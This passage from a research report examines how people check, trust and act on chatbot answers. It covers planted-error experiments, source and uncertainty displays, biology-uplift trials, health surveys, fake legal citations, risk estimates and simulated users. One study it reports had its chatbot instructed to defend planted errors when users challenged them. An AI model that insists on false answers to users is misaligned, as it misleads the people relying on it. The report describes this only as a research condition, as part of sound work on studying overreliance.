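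People checked more when the answers were false. For short videos, the share of answers where people asked the assistant first and then watched the relevant part rose from 7.9% to 15.7%, and for longer ones from 9.9% to 13.8%. So a minority noticed something, which is more than Yazan and colleagues' trivia players did. Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

Participants first learned from two rounds of good answers that the assistant was reliable, much as real users do over months of mostly good answers. The design therefore imitates everyday trust better than one in which half of the replies are wrong from the start. But participants were paid for their time and the answers had no consequences for them, so accepting a plausible reply was a sensible way to finish. The 51.3% is better evidence of how people act when they don't care much about an answer than of how they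 would act on one about their own medicine.

### Signs of overreliance in the clicks

If overreliance affects how people use the screen, researchers could look for signs of it in records where nobody knows which answers were wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, asked 77 people to rank the usefulness of items in a survival scenario, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's help contained planted errors, such as wrong admission prices, and software logged every click, scroll and paste. For the article and the trip, the study measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that reached the person's final work.

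Five patterns went with more or less overreliance:

- On the trip, people with many errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with few errors did so one to three times and edited what they had pasted.
- People with few errors started by reading the task itself.
- When ranking items, people who relied heavily on the chatbot went back to its answer for each item, while others read it once and then worked alone.
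- In the summary, people with many errors scrolled quickly and pasted long passages at the end, while careful ones made small changes in specific places.
- Some people hesitated for a long time before asking the chatbot, then adopted its answer anyway.

The first pattern is partly true by definition, because someone who pastes a paragraph containing an error has usually kept the error. Reading the task first is a more interesting sign, since it happens before the person has seen any errors. The last pattern comes from only nine people. The analysis found 154 clusters of behaviour and kept 54, of which 18 showed clearly high or low overreliance, so some of those 18 could easily be absent from a new sample.

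The chatbot also had instructions to defend its errors in the article when people challenged it, and each task had a 15-minute limit. These conditions put people who question the chatbot at a disadvantage compared with those who ignore it. Still, a chatbot company or a browser extension could easily record when someone copies text from an answer and doesn't edit it, which would at least narrow down which answers to ask people about.

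### What the screen shows next to the answer

The way an AI assistant displays its sources can change how much people look at them without changing how often people catch errors. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write short essays on policy questions with an AI assistant that cited its sources in one of four layouts.

| Layout | Average times people hovered over a source card | Average time spent reading opened sources |
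|---|---|---|
| List that people have to open | 5 | 69 seconds |
| Card that appears over the citation | 6 | 23 seconds |
| List below each reply | 26 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar next to the text | 33 | 52 seconds |

People glanced at many sources when the list was visible. Few opened the hidden list, but those who did read for longer. In all four layouts, people clicked through to a full source less than once per message. The layout had no clear effect on trust or confidence. When replies contained many citations, essays written with the sidebar scored better for critical thinking, but an AI model did the scoring. Everyone had to cite at least four sources to finish, which most people asking a chatbot a question don't have to do. None of the replies contained planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether the extra glances would have helped people catch any.

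A display helps people catch errors only if it directs their checking toward wrong answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal (2026)*, people who saw no sign of uncertainty checked right and wrong answers about equally often, as in the trivia experiment. Marking uncertain words made no difference. With a display of how uncertain the whole answer was, 51% reported searching the internet when the AI was wrong and 40% when it was right. When the display marked uncertainty about the relations between things in the answer, people clicked links for about 12% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. These gains are modest, and most wrong answers still got no click.

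Other displays can make people less accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe (2026)*, people checked AI answers with known errors using the full source document, a tool that retrieved relevant passages, or an AI explanation of whether the source supported the claim. They were faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as accurate. The explanation was fast too, but people relied on it too much and became less accurate, especially with long answers. Blanchard and colleagues also found in their review that sources make checking easier, while explanations can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects.

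The largest experiment, in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot reply. The replies were randomly right or wrong, and most carried a factuality indicator, such as a confidence label, a percentage or a row of source icons. One wrong reply gave five times the usual starting dose of a blood pressure drug. People rated right replies as only slightly more accurate than wrong ones (3.78 against 3.63 out of 5). A high-confidence indicator raised the rating by 0.15 compared with a low-confidence one, about the same as the gap between right and wrong replies. The indicators were random, so half of them misled people, and their usefulness in a real product would depend on their accuracy.

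The type of indicator made little difference, and that small difference disappeared once people learned whether the reply was right. The disappearance is weak evidence against the indicators, because people who know the truth no longer need them, and real users are rarely told. People lost more trust in the chatbot when it had expressed high confidence in a wrong reply. The bigger limitation is that participants could not check anything, so a label that would prompt people to open a leaflet would have scored no better than one that wouldn't.

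### Trials of whole harmful tasks

Planting errors in AI answers is of little use for studying misuse, because a wrong answer that users fail to catch when they check it can protect the public. Researchers instead randomly assign some people to use AI and the web and others to use only the web, then compare how many in each group finish the task.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks chosen to stand in for a potentially dangerous kind of laboratory work. One group had the leading AI models with their safety filters off, and the other had the ordinary web with AI blocked. Assessors judged the work without knowing which group it came from, and people who left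 early or missed too many sessions counted as not having finished.

Four of 77 people (5.2%) in the AI group and five of 76 (6.6%) in the web group completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group came to think that AI was less helpful, while people in the web group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

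Work on a screen gave a very different result. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, as they did in Bean and colleagues' medical scenarios. Part of the difference between the two trials probably comes from the hands-on work, which a chatbot can describe but not do, but the tasks and the people also differed, so we can't tell how much.

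The laboratory result also goes out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published it about six months after the last session, and by then developers had released stronger models. A team could rerun only the AI group with each new model and compare it with the earlier web group. That would halve the number of people needed each time, but people would no longer be randomly assigned to the two groups, so any difference in who signed up could look like an effect of the new model.

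## Following answers into action and estimating the risk

An experiment ends when people submit their answers, so it can't show whether anyone then took a tablet, cancelled an appointment or sent a document. To find out, researchers can ask people again days later, look for records of what they did, or start from known cases of harm.

### Asking again, and looking for records

People's opinions of advice are a poor guide to how they act on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. People rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. The ratings alone would have suggested an influence on behaviour that the donations didn't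 show. Advice about an unfamiliar drug could well have more effect, because many people already have settled habits about giving.

Some researchers do ask about actions. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week study of 1,400 US adults. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems, such as whether to end a friendship, and reported in surveys along the way what they had done because of the advice. A group without AI answered surveys only at the start and the end, so there are no comparable reports of their actions, and someone who ended a friendship after talking to the AI might have done so anyway.

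For questions about medicines, a team could ask people on the day they get an answer, "What are you going to do now?" and later, "What did you do, and would you have done it without the answer?" The time between the two should fit the action, such as a day for a painkiller and perhaps two weeks for a doctor's appointment.

Many people won't reply to the later question. Suppose 300 people get it, 200 reply, and 80 of those acted on what the chatbot told them. That is 40% of those who replied, but the true share of all 300 lies between 27% (if none of the other 100 acted) and 60% (if they all did). People who fell ill may be among those who didn't reply, so phoning a random sample of the nonrespondents is worthwhile.

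The risk formula uses the share of people who act on *wrong* answers that got past their checks, so an expert has to grade the answers before anyone can use the replies. If the expert finds a dangerous answer, the team has to warn the person. The caller can use the same phone call to ask what the person has done, as long as they ask before explaining the mistake.

Records such as pharmacy purchases, bookings and submitted documents don't depend on memory. A team could also use them to check people's accounts, by counting how many of those who say they saw a doctor had an appointment. But records don't show why somebody acted, and they miss inaction. Someone who reads that their chest pain is probably indigestion and stays at home leaves no record. This gap is serious because people tend to err towards doing too little. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, participants in every group,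 with or without a chatbot, tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was.

Incident collections start from the harm. The AI Incident Database, on its page *large language model developers*, groups press reports about one event under a single numbered incident, so an event with dozens of articles counts once. Researchers can learn from such a collection what kinds of harm are possible, but not how common each kind is, because journalists write about a school shooting and not about someone who felt faint after mixing two drugs.

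### Health advice: what surveys have found

Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked 297 people recruited online in May 2024 where they had looked for health information in the past year. Sixty-three (21%) had used a chatbot. For each source, participants said whether they had cross-checked the information and whether they had followed it.

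| Source | Users | Cross-checked | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |

Of the chatbot users, 12 had checked the health advice and 30 had followed it. (The percentages fit 62 people, so one probably skipped the questions.) Even if all 12 checkers also followed the advice, 18 people (29%) followed it without reporting any check. If none of the checkers followed it, the figure is 30 people (48%).

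Yun and Bickmore interpret the low rates of both checking chatbot answers and following their advice as a sign that people are more cautious with chatbots. Following less advice is cautious, but checking less is cautious only if people skip the check because they have already decided to ignore the answer. The data can't show whether that is the reason, because they come from two separate yes-or-no questions about a whole year.

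For search engines, the most common check was to ask a health professional (40 of 132 mentions). None of the 16 mentions for chatbots was of a professional, though about five would have been at the same rate. Instead, people named web searches, reputable websites, books and papers, and one podcast.

The sample had only 62 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the checking rate runs from about 11% to 31%. Participants were 36 years old on average, and all of them did paid online work. The chatbots were those of early 2024, and far more people use chatbots now.

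Alon and Levkovich (2026), in *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, searched ten sources for research on the subject, found 3,004 records and kept 27 studies. A study could count towards several outcomes.

| What the study measured | Studies (of 27) |
|---|---|
| Intention to use | 19 |
| Actual use | 13 |
| Trust or credibility | 7 |
| Verification | 6 |
| Reliance | 4 |
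| Preference or switching | 4 |
| What people did afterwards | 1 |

The one study of what people did after using these tools was a US survey in which respondents reported taking the information to a doctor, requesting a test or referral, or taking medication. The other nineteen studies addressed whether people would use the tools.

The real gap is probably a little smaller. The review cites Yun and Bickmore's survey as background but doesn't count it among the 27, although the survey covered both checking and following. The review also left out preprints and stopped searching on 8 January 2026, a month before Bean and colleagues published their trial.

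Alon and Levkovich conclude that people check more when they see the stakes as higher, which agrees with what people told CNTI's interviewers. But the studies of verification covered general health questions, sexual health and cognitive disorders, not cancer, chronic disease or surgery, where a wrong answer could do the most damage. Most of the evidence is also self-reported, and only two of the 27 studies were experiments.

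### Court filings with invented citations

In most fields, nobody publishes the mistakes that people fail to catch, but courts do. When a lawyer files an argument that relies on a case a chatbot made up, the judge may write a decision about it. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes the best-known example, from 2023, when a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

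Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers. People can also be misled without opening a chatbot. A Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) describes a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary case, apparently from an AI response that came up during an internet search.

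The count is a minimum. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, with a few judgement calls. It is not meant to cover every fake citation. A fake citation is included only if the person filing it misses it, an opponent or judge notices it, the court writes about it, and the decision reaches Charlotin.

Its counts for past periods also keep changing. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 at the end of December 2025. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. These 1,390 cases and the earlier 712 add up to 2,102, which is 232 fewer than the current total. The most likely explanation is that Charlotin has since added older decisions. The counts for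 the latest quarters may therefore grow too, though probably not enough to reverse the fall.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the decline, and told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but the count can't settle it, because a rate also needs a denominator: the number of filings that people prepared with AI. Nobody knows that number. Take the 376 cases from the third quarter and two sets of invented assumptions:

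| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Share of fakes that end up in the database | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| Actual filings with fakes | 1,880 | 752 |
| Rate | 0.38% | 0.015% |

The rates differ by a factor of 25 although the count is the same. The denominator is also changing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI use in filings grew at all during 2026, the rate fell faster than the count.

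UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found AI legal research tools hallucinating at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates are shares of answers in a test, so they include errors a lawyer might catch before filing. The database, on the other hand, includes only errors that got past whoever filed them. Neither source shows how often checking fails to catch a wrong answer.

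Researchers could calculate a proper rate for American federal courts. The Free Law Project, where Hicks writes, runs a free service that checks citations against the more than 18 million citations in its collection and flags those it can't find. A team could draw a random sample of filings, run every citation through the service, and have a person look up the flagged ones, since some would be typing errors or cases missing from the collection. Filings from before 2022 would show how often lawyers got citations wrong without chatbots. The rate would cover all filings, not only those prepared with AI.

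The database would still cover only the easiest error to spot. Hicks also lists real cases that don't support the point, rulings that a higher court has overturned, and arguments that give away something the client needed. A lawyer has to read the case to catch the first and know the client to catch the last. If better models invent fewer cases but still make these other mistakes, the number of new entries in the database will fall faster than the harm.

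### A full estimate

The risk formula from earlier in the report can now take a number for every factor except severity. All the figures here are invented. Of 10,000 conversations with a chatbot:

- 30% seek health information: 3,000
- 6% of those get a materially wrong answer: 180
- 70% of the wrong answers survive checking: 126
- people act on 40% of the survivors: about 50

The 50 are people who act on a wrong answer, and most of them may come to no harm. If one in 50 needed a doctor as a result, that would be one extra visit for every 10,000 conversations. Like the patient's 2.7%, the 50 is a gross figure.

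Each input comes from a different method.

| Input | Value | Plausible range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks health information | 30% | Held fixed | Conversation logs, with the labelling model's mistakes corrected |
| Answer is wrong | 6% | 3–9% | Pharmacists or doctors grading a random sample of logged answers |
| Error survives checking | 70% | 50–90% | Experiments with planted errors, compared with diaries and pop-up questions |
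| Person acts on it | 40% | 20–60% | Follow-up questions days later, with records for some people |

If all three ranges are at their low end, the estimate is 3,000 × 3% × 50% × 20% = 9 people. At the high end, it is 3,000 × 9% × 90% × 60% = 146. All three guesses are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. Treating the ranges as 95% intervals with independent errors gives roughly 20 to 90 people.

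The 30% is high for a general chatbot. In the donated ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, about 10% of conversations were about health, which would lower the estimate from 50 to 17. This share is easy to measure, so there is no need to guess it.

To see which input to measure next, vary one at a time and hold the others at their central values:

| Input varied | People who act on a wrong answer |
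|---|---|
| Answer is wrong, 3–9% | 25 to 76 |
| Error survives checking, 50–90% | 36 to 65 |
| Person acts on it, 20–60% | 25 to 76 |

The error rate and the acting rate add equally to the uncertainty in the estimate, and survival adds less because its range is proportionally narrower. The team should measure the error rate first, because it is cheaper to measure and they can't measure acting without knowing which answers were wrong. If experts grade 1,000 answers and find 60 wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 4.7% to 7.6%, which narrows the error-rate row of the table to between 39 and 64 people.

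The acting rate is harder to estimate. To find 126 people whose checks failed to catch a wrong answer, the team would have to grade about 3,000 answers, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each. If all 126 replied and 40% had acted, the interval would run from 32% to 49%. The study would also measure the other two inputs on the same people, and the next two examples show why that is especially useful.

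### When the inputs don't belong together

Published figures are a poor way to fill the gaps. Yun and Bickmore found that 19.4% of chatbot users cross-checked and 48.4% followed the advice, but the 19.4% is the share of people who checked anything in a year, not the share of wrong answers that anyone caught. The 48.4% is the share of people who followed some advice, most of which was presumably right. Assuming that 80.6% of errors go uncaught and that people act on 48.4% of those would give 180 × 0.806 × 0.484 = 70 people, an estimate these figures don't support.

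Even when the units match, the rates may come from different groups. If the error rate comes from logs, the survival rate from paid volunteers in an experiment, and the acting rate from a survey of patients, each rate may be correct for its own group, but their product does not give the risk for any of those groups.

The people who get wrong answers can also be the ones who check poorly. For example, half of the 3,000 health conversations might come from people who describe their problem clearly and check the answers well, and the other half from people who do neither.

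| | Clear and careful | Vague and trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Wrong answers | 2% → 30 | 10% → 150 |
| Survive checking | 50% → 15 | 90% → 135 |
| Acted on | 20% → 3 | 60% → 81 |

The simple averages of the rows are still 6%, 70% and 40%, but 84 people act on a wrong answer rather than 50. If the wrong answers went mainly to the careful people, for example because they asked harder questions, the total would be 31.

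There is some evidence for the worse case. In Bean and colleagues' trial, chatbots went wrong partly because people left out symptoms, so the people least able to describe their problem got the worst answers. (Luck also played a part. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a bleed on the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.) Some subjects can also be harder both for the chatbot and for the person checking it. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* cites a test in which GPT-3.5 got 80% of questions about blood pressure guidelines right, but only 36% where the evidence was weaker. That model is long out of date, but weak evidence will probably still make answers less reliable and harder to check, because the sources a person might check against are unclear too.

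The link with personal traits looks weaker. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, people who rated themselves better at finding and judging health information online checked slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), and people with a more favourable view of AI checked slightly less (−0.13). Each trait explains less than 2% of the variation in checking, and both correlations cover all sources, not only chatbots.

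A team can avoid the problem by measuring each input only among the cases that reach it. In the table, 150 of the 180 wrong answers survive checking (83%), and people act on 84 of those 150 (56%). The formula then gives the correct count, 84. An experiment that plants the same errors for everyone can't produce the 83%, because it gives careful and trusting people equal numbers of wrong answers. But the team can use it to measure the survival rate in each group, then weight the groups by how many wrong answers each receives in real logs.

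### Better tests before release

Developers can't run a follow-up study on a chatbot that isn't out yet, but they can build tests from people's episodes with earlier chatbots.

For the person with the bad back, an ordinary test item would be "Is ibuprofen safe with blood pressure tablets?" with a model answer. An item built from the episode would also include the facts the person could have supplied (the names on the two boxes), a fact they would get wrong if asked (they would say neither is a water tablet), and what they were about to do. To pass, the chatbot would have to ask for the names or make it very clear that the answer depends on them, and a correct general answer alone wouldn't be enough.

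Episode data can also supply the weights. Suppose nine questions in ten come from people like the pharmacy student, who act on 2% of wrong answers, and one in ten from people like the patient, who act on 54%. (These are the invented figures from the student and patient example.) A developer is choosing between two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to students | 5% | 4% |
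| Wrong answers to patients | 5% | 8% |
| Overall error rate | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Acted-on errors per 1,000 questions | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Model B wins on the ordinary score and leads to 40% more acted-on errors.

Such a test needs people's consent, and somebody has to rewrite the chats so that nobody can recognise the people in them. The test also stops being useful once a model has trained on its items, because a good score then shows only that the model has seen them.

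### Simulated users

A fixed list of questions can't test whether a chatbot asks the right thing in its second message, because that message depends on how the user replies to the first. Developers increasingly have another language model play the user, which is cheap and fast. Recent evidence indicates that these simulated users behave differently from people, in ways that matter for studying how people check answers and act on them.

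In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave 24 simulators the goals of real WildChat users and compared the resulting conversations with the real ones. They grouped conversations by how the user behaved and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups, with 0 meaning no difference. On coding tasks, two sets of real users differed by 0.03, while the closest simulator, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.25. The gap was wider for writing tasks. Real users were often terse and bossy, while the simulator was friendly and often said thanks. It did reproduce some useful habits, such as rejecting a proposed solution and pointing out errors. Mixing two different simulators narrowed the gap slightly.

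Test results can also differ between simulated users and real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared people and simulators on the same customer service tasks, such as changing an order, with the same AI agent (GPT-4o). Changing the model that played the user raised the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 31% of real Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% of the time with people.

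Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is an artefact of how the team sorted them. It used five simulated runs, and a task that fails all five will sometimes succeed on a sixth, whether the user is simulated or real. The differences between groups of people are harder to explain away. The agent succeeded with 51% of speakers of standard American English and 39% of speakers of African American English, and the simulators also predicted the second group's results less accurately. Most of this is hidden in the overall average for Americans, which was 45%, close to the 50% that simulated users reached on the same balanced set of tasks.

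*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) comes closest to the decision this report is about. It starts from an experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to use the full answer or look the matter up themselves. People relied on about 87% of answers that began with strong certainty and 9% of those that sounded unsure. Wang and Hu gave language models the same choice. The best model missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average, only slightly better than the 27.2 points from guessing the overall human average every time. One small model always looked the answer up, and another relied on most of the answers that sounded unsure. All were open models, none near the current frontier, so a newer one might do better. Until one is shown to, a simulated user shouldn't supply the survival rate or the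 acting rate in an estimate.

Simulators are also too consistent. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients chose a course of action ten times for each of 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario. In 26 of the combinations, they were either right every time or wrong every time. Real people given the same chatbot and scenario varied. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* reports a similar problem with simulated patients reading hospital documents. They were most reliable for groups whose members respond alike and least reliable for mixed groups, which are the reason for running such a test.

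Simulators seem to do better when they have better information about real users. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulators that received profiles of real users, including their background and writing style, gave AI assistants ratings that correlated with people's at about 0.7 for both maths tutoring and document writing. Episode data could supply such profiles for health questions, including what the person doesn't know. But rating an assistant is different from deciding to take a tablet, so the 0.7 correlation may not carry over to such decisions.

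Developers can sensibly use simulators to look for failures on a large scale, with people reading the worst conversations. Before relying on simulators to choose between two models, a developer should also test both models with a few hundred real people and check whether the simulated and real tests favor the same one. The developer should repeat this comparison whenever the chatbot or the simulator changes, and report the results separately for groups such as older people and those who write in a second language.
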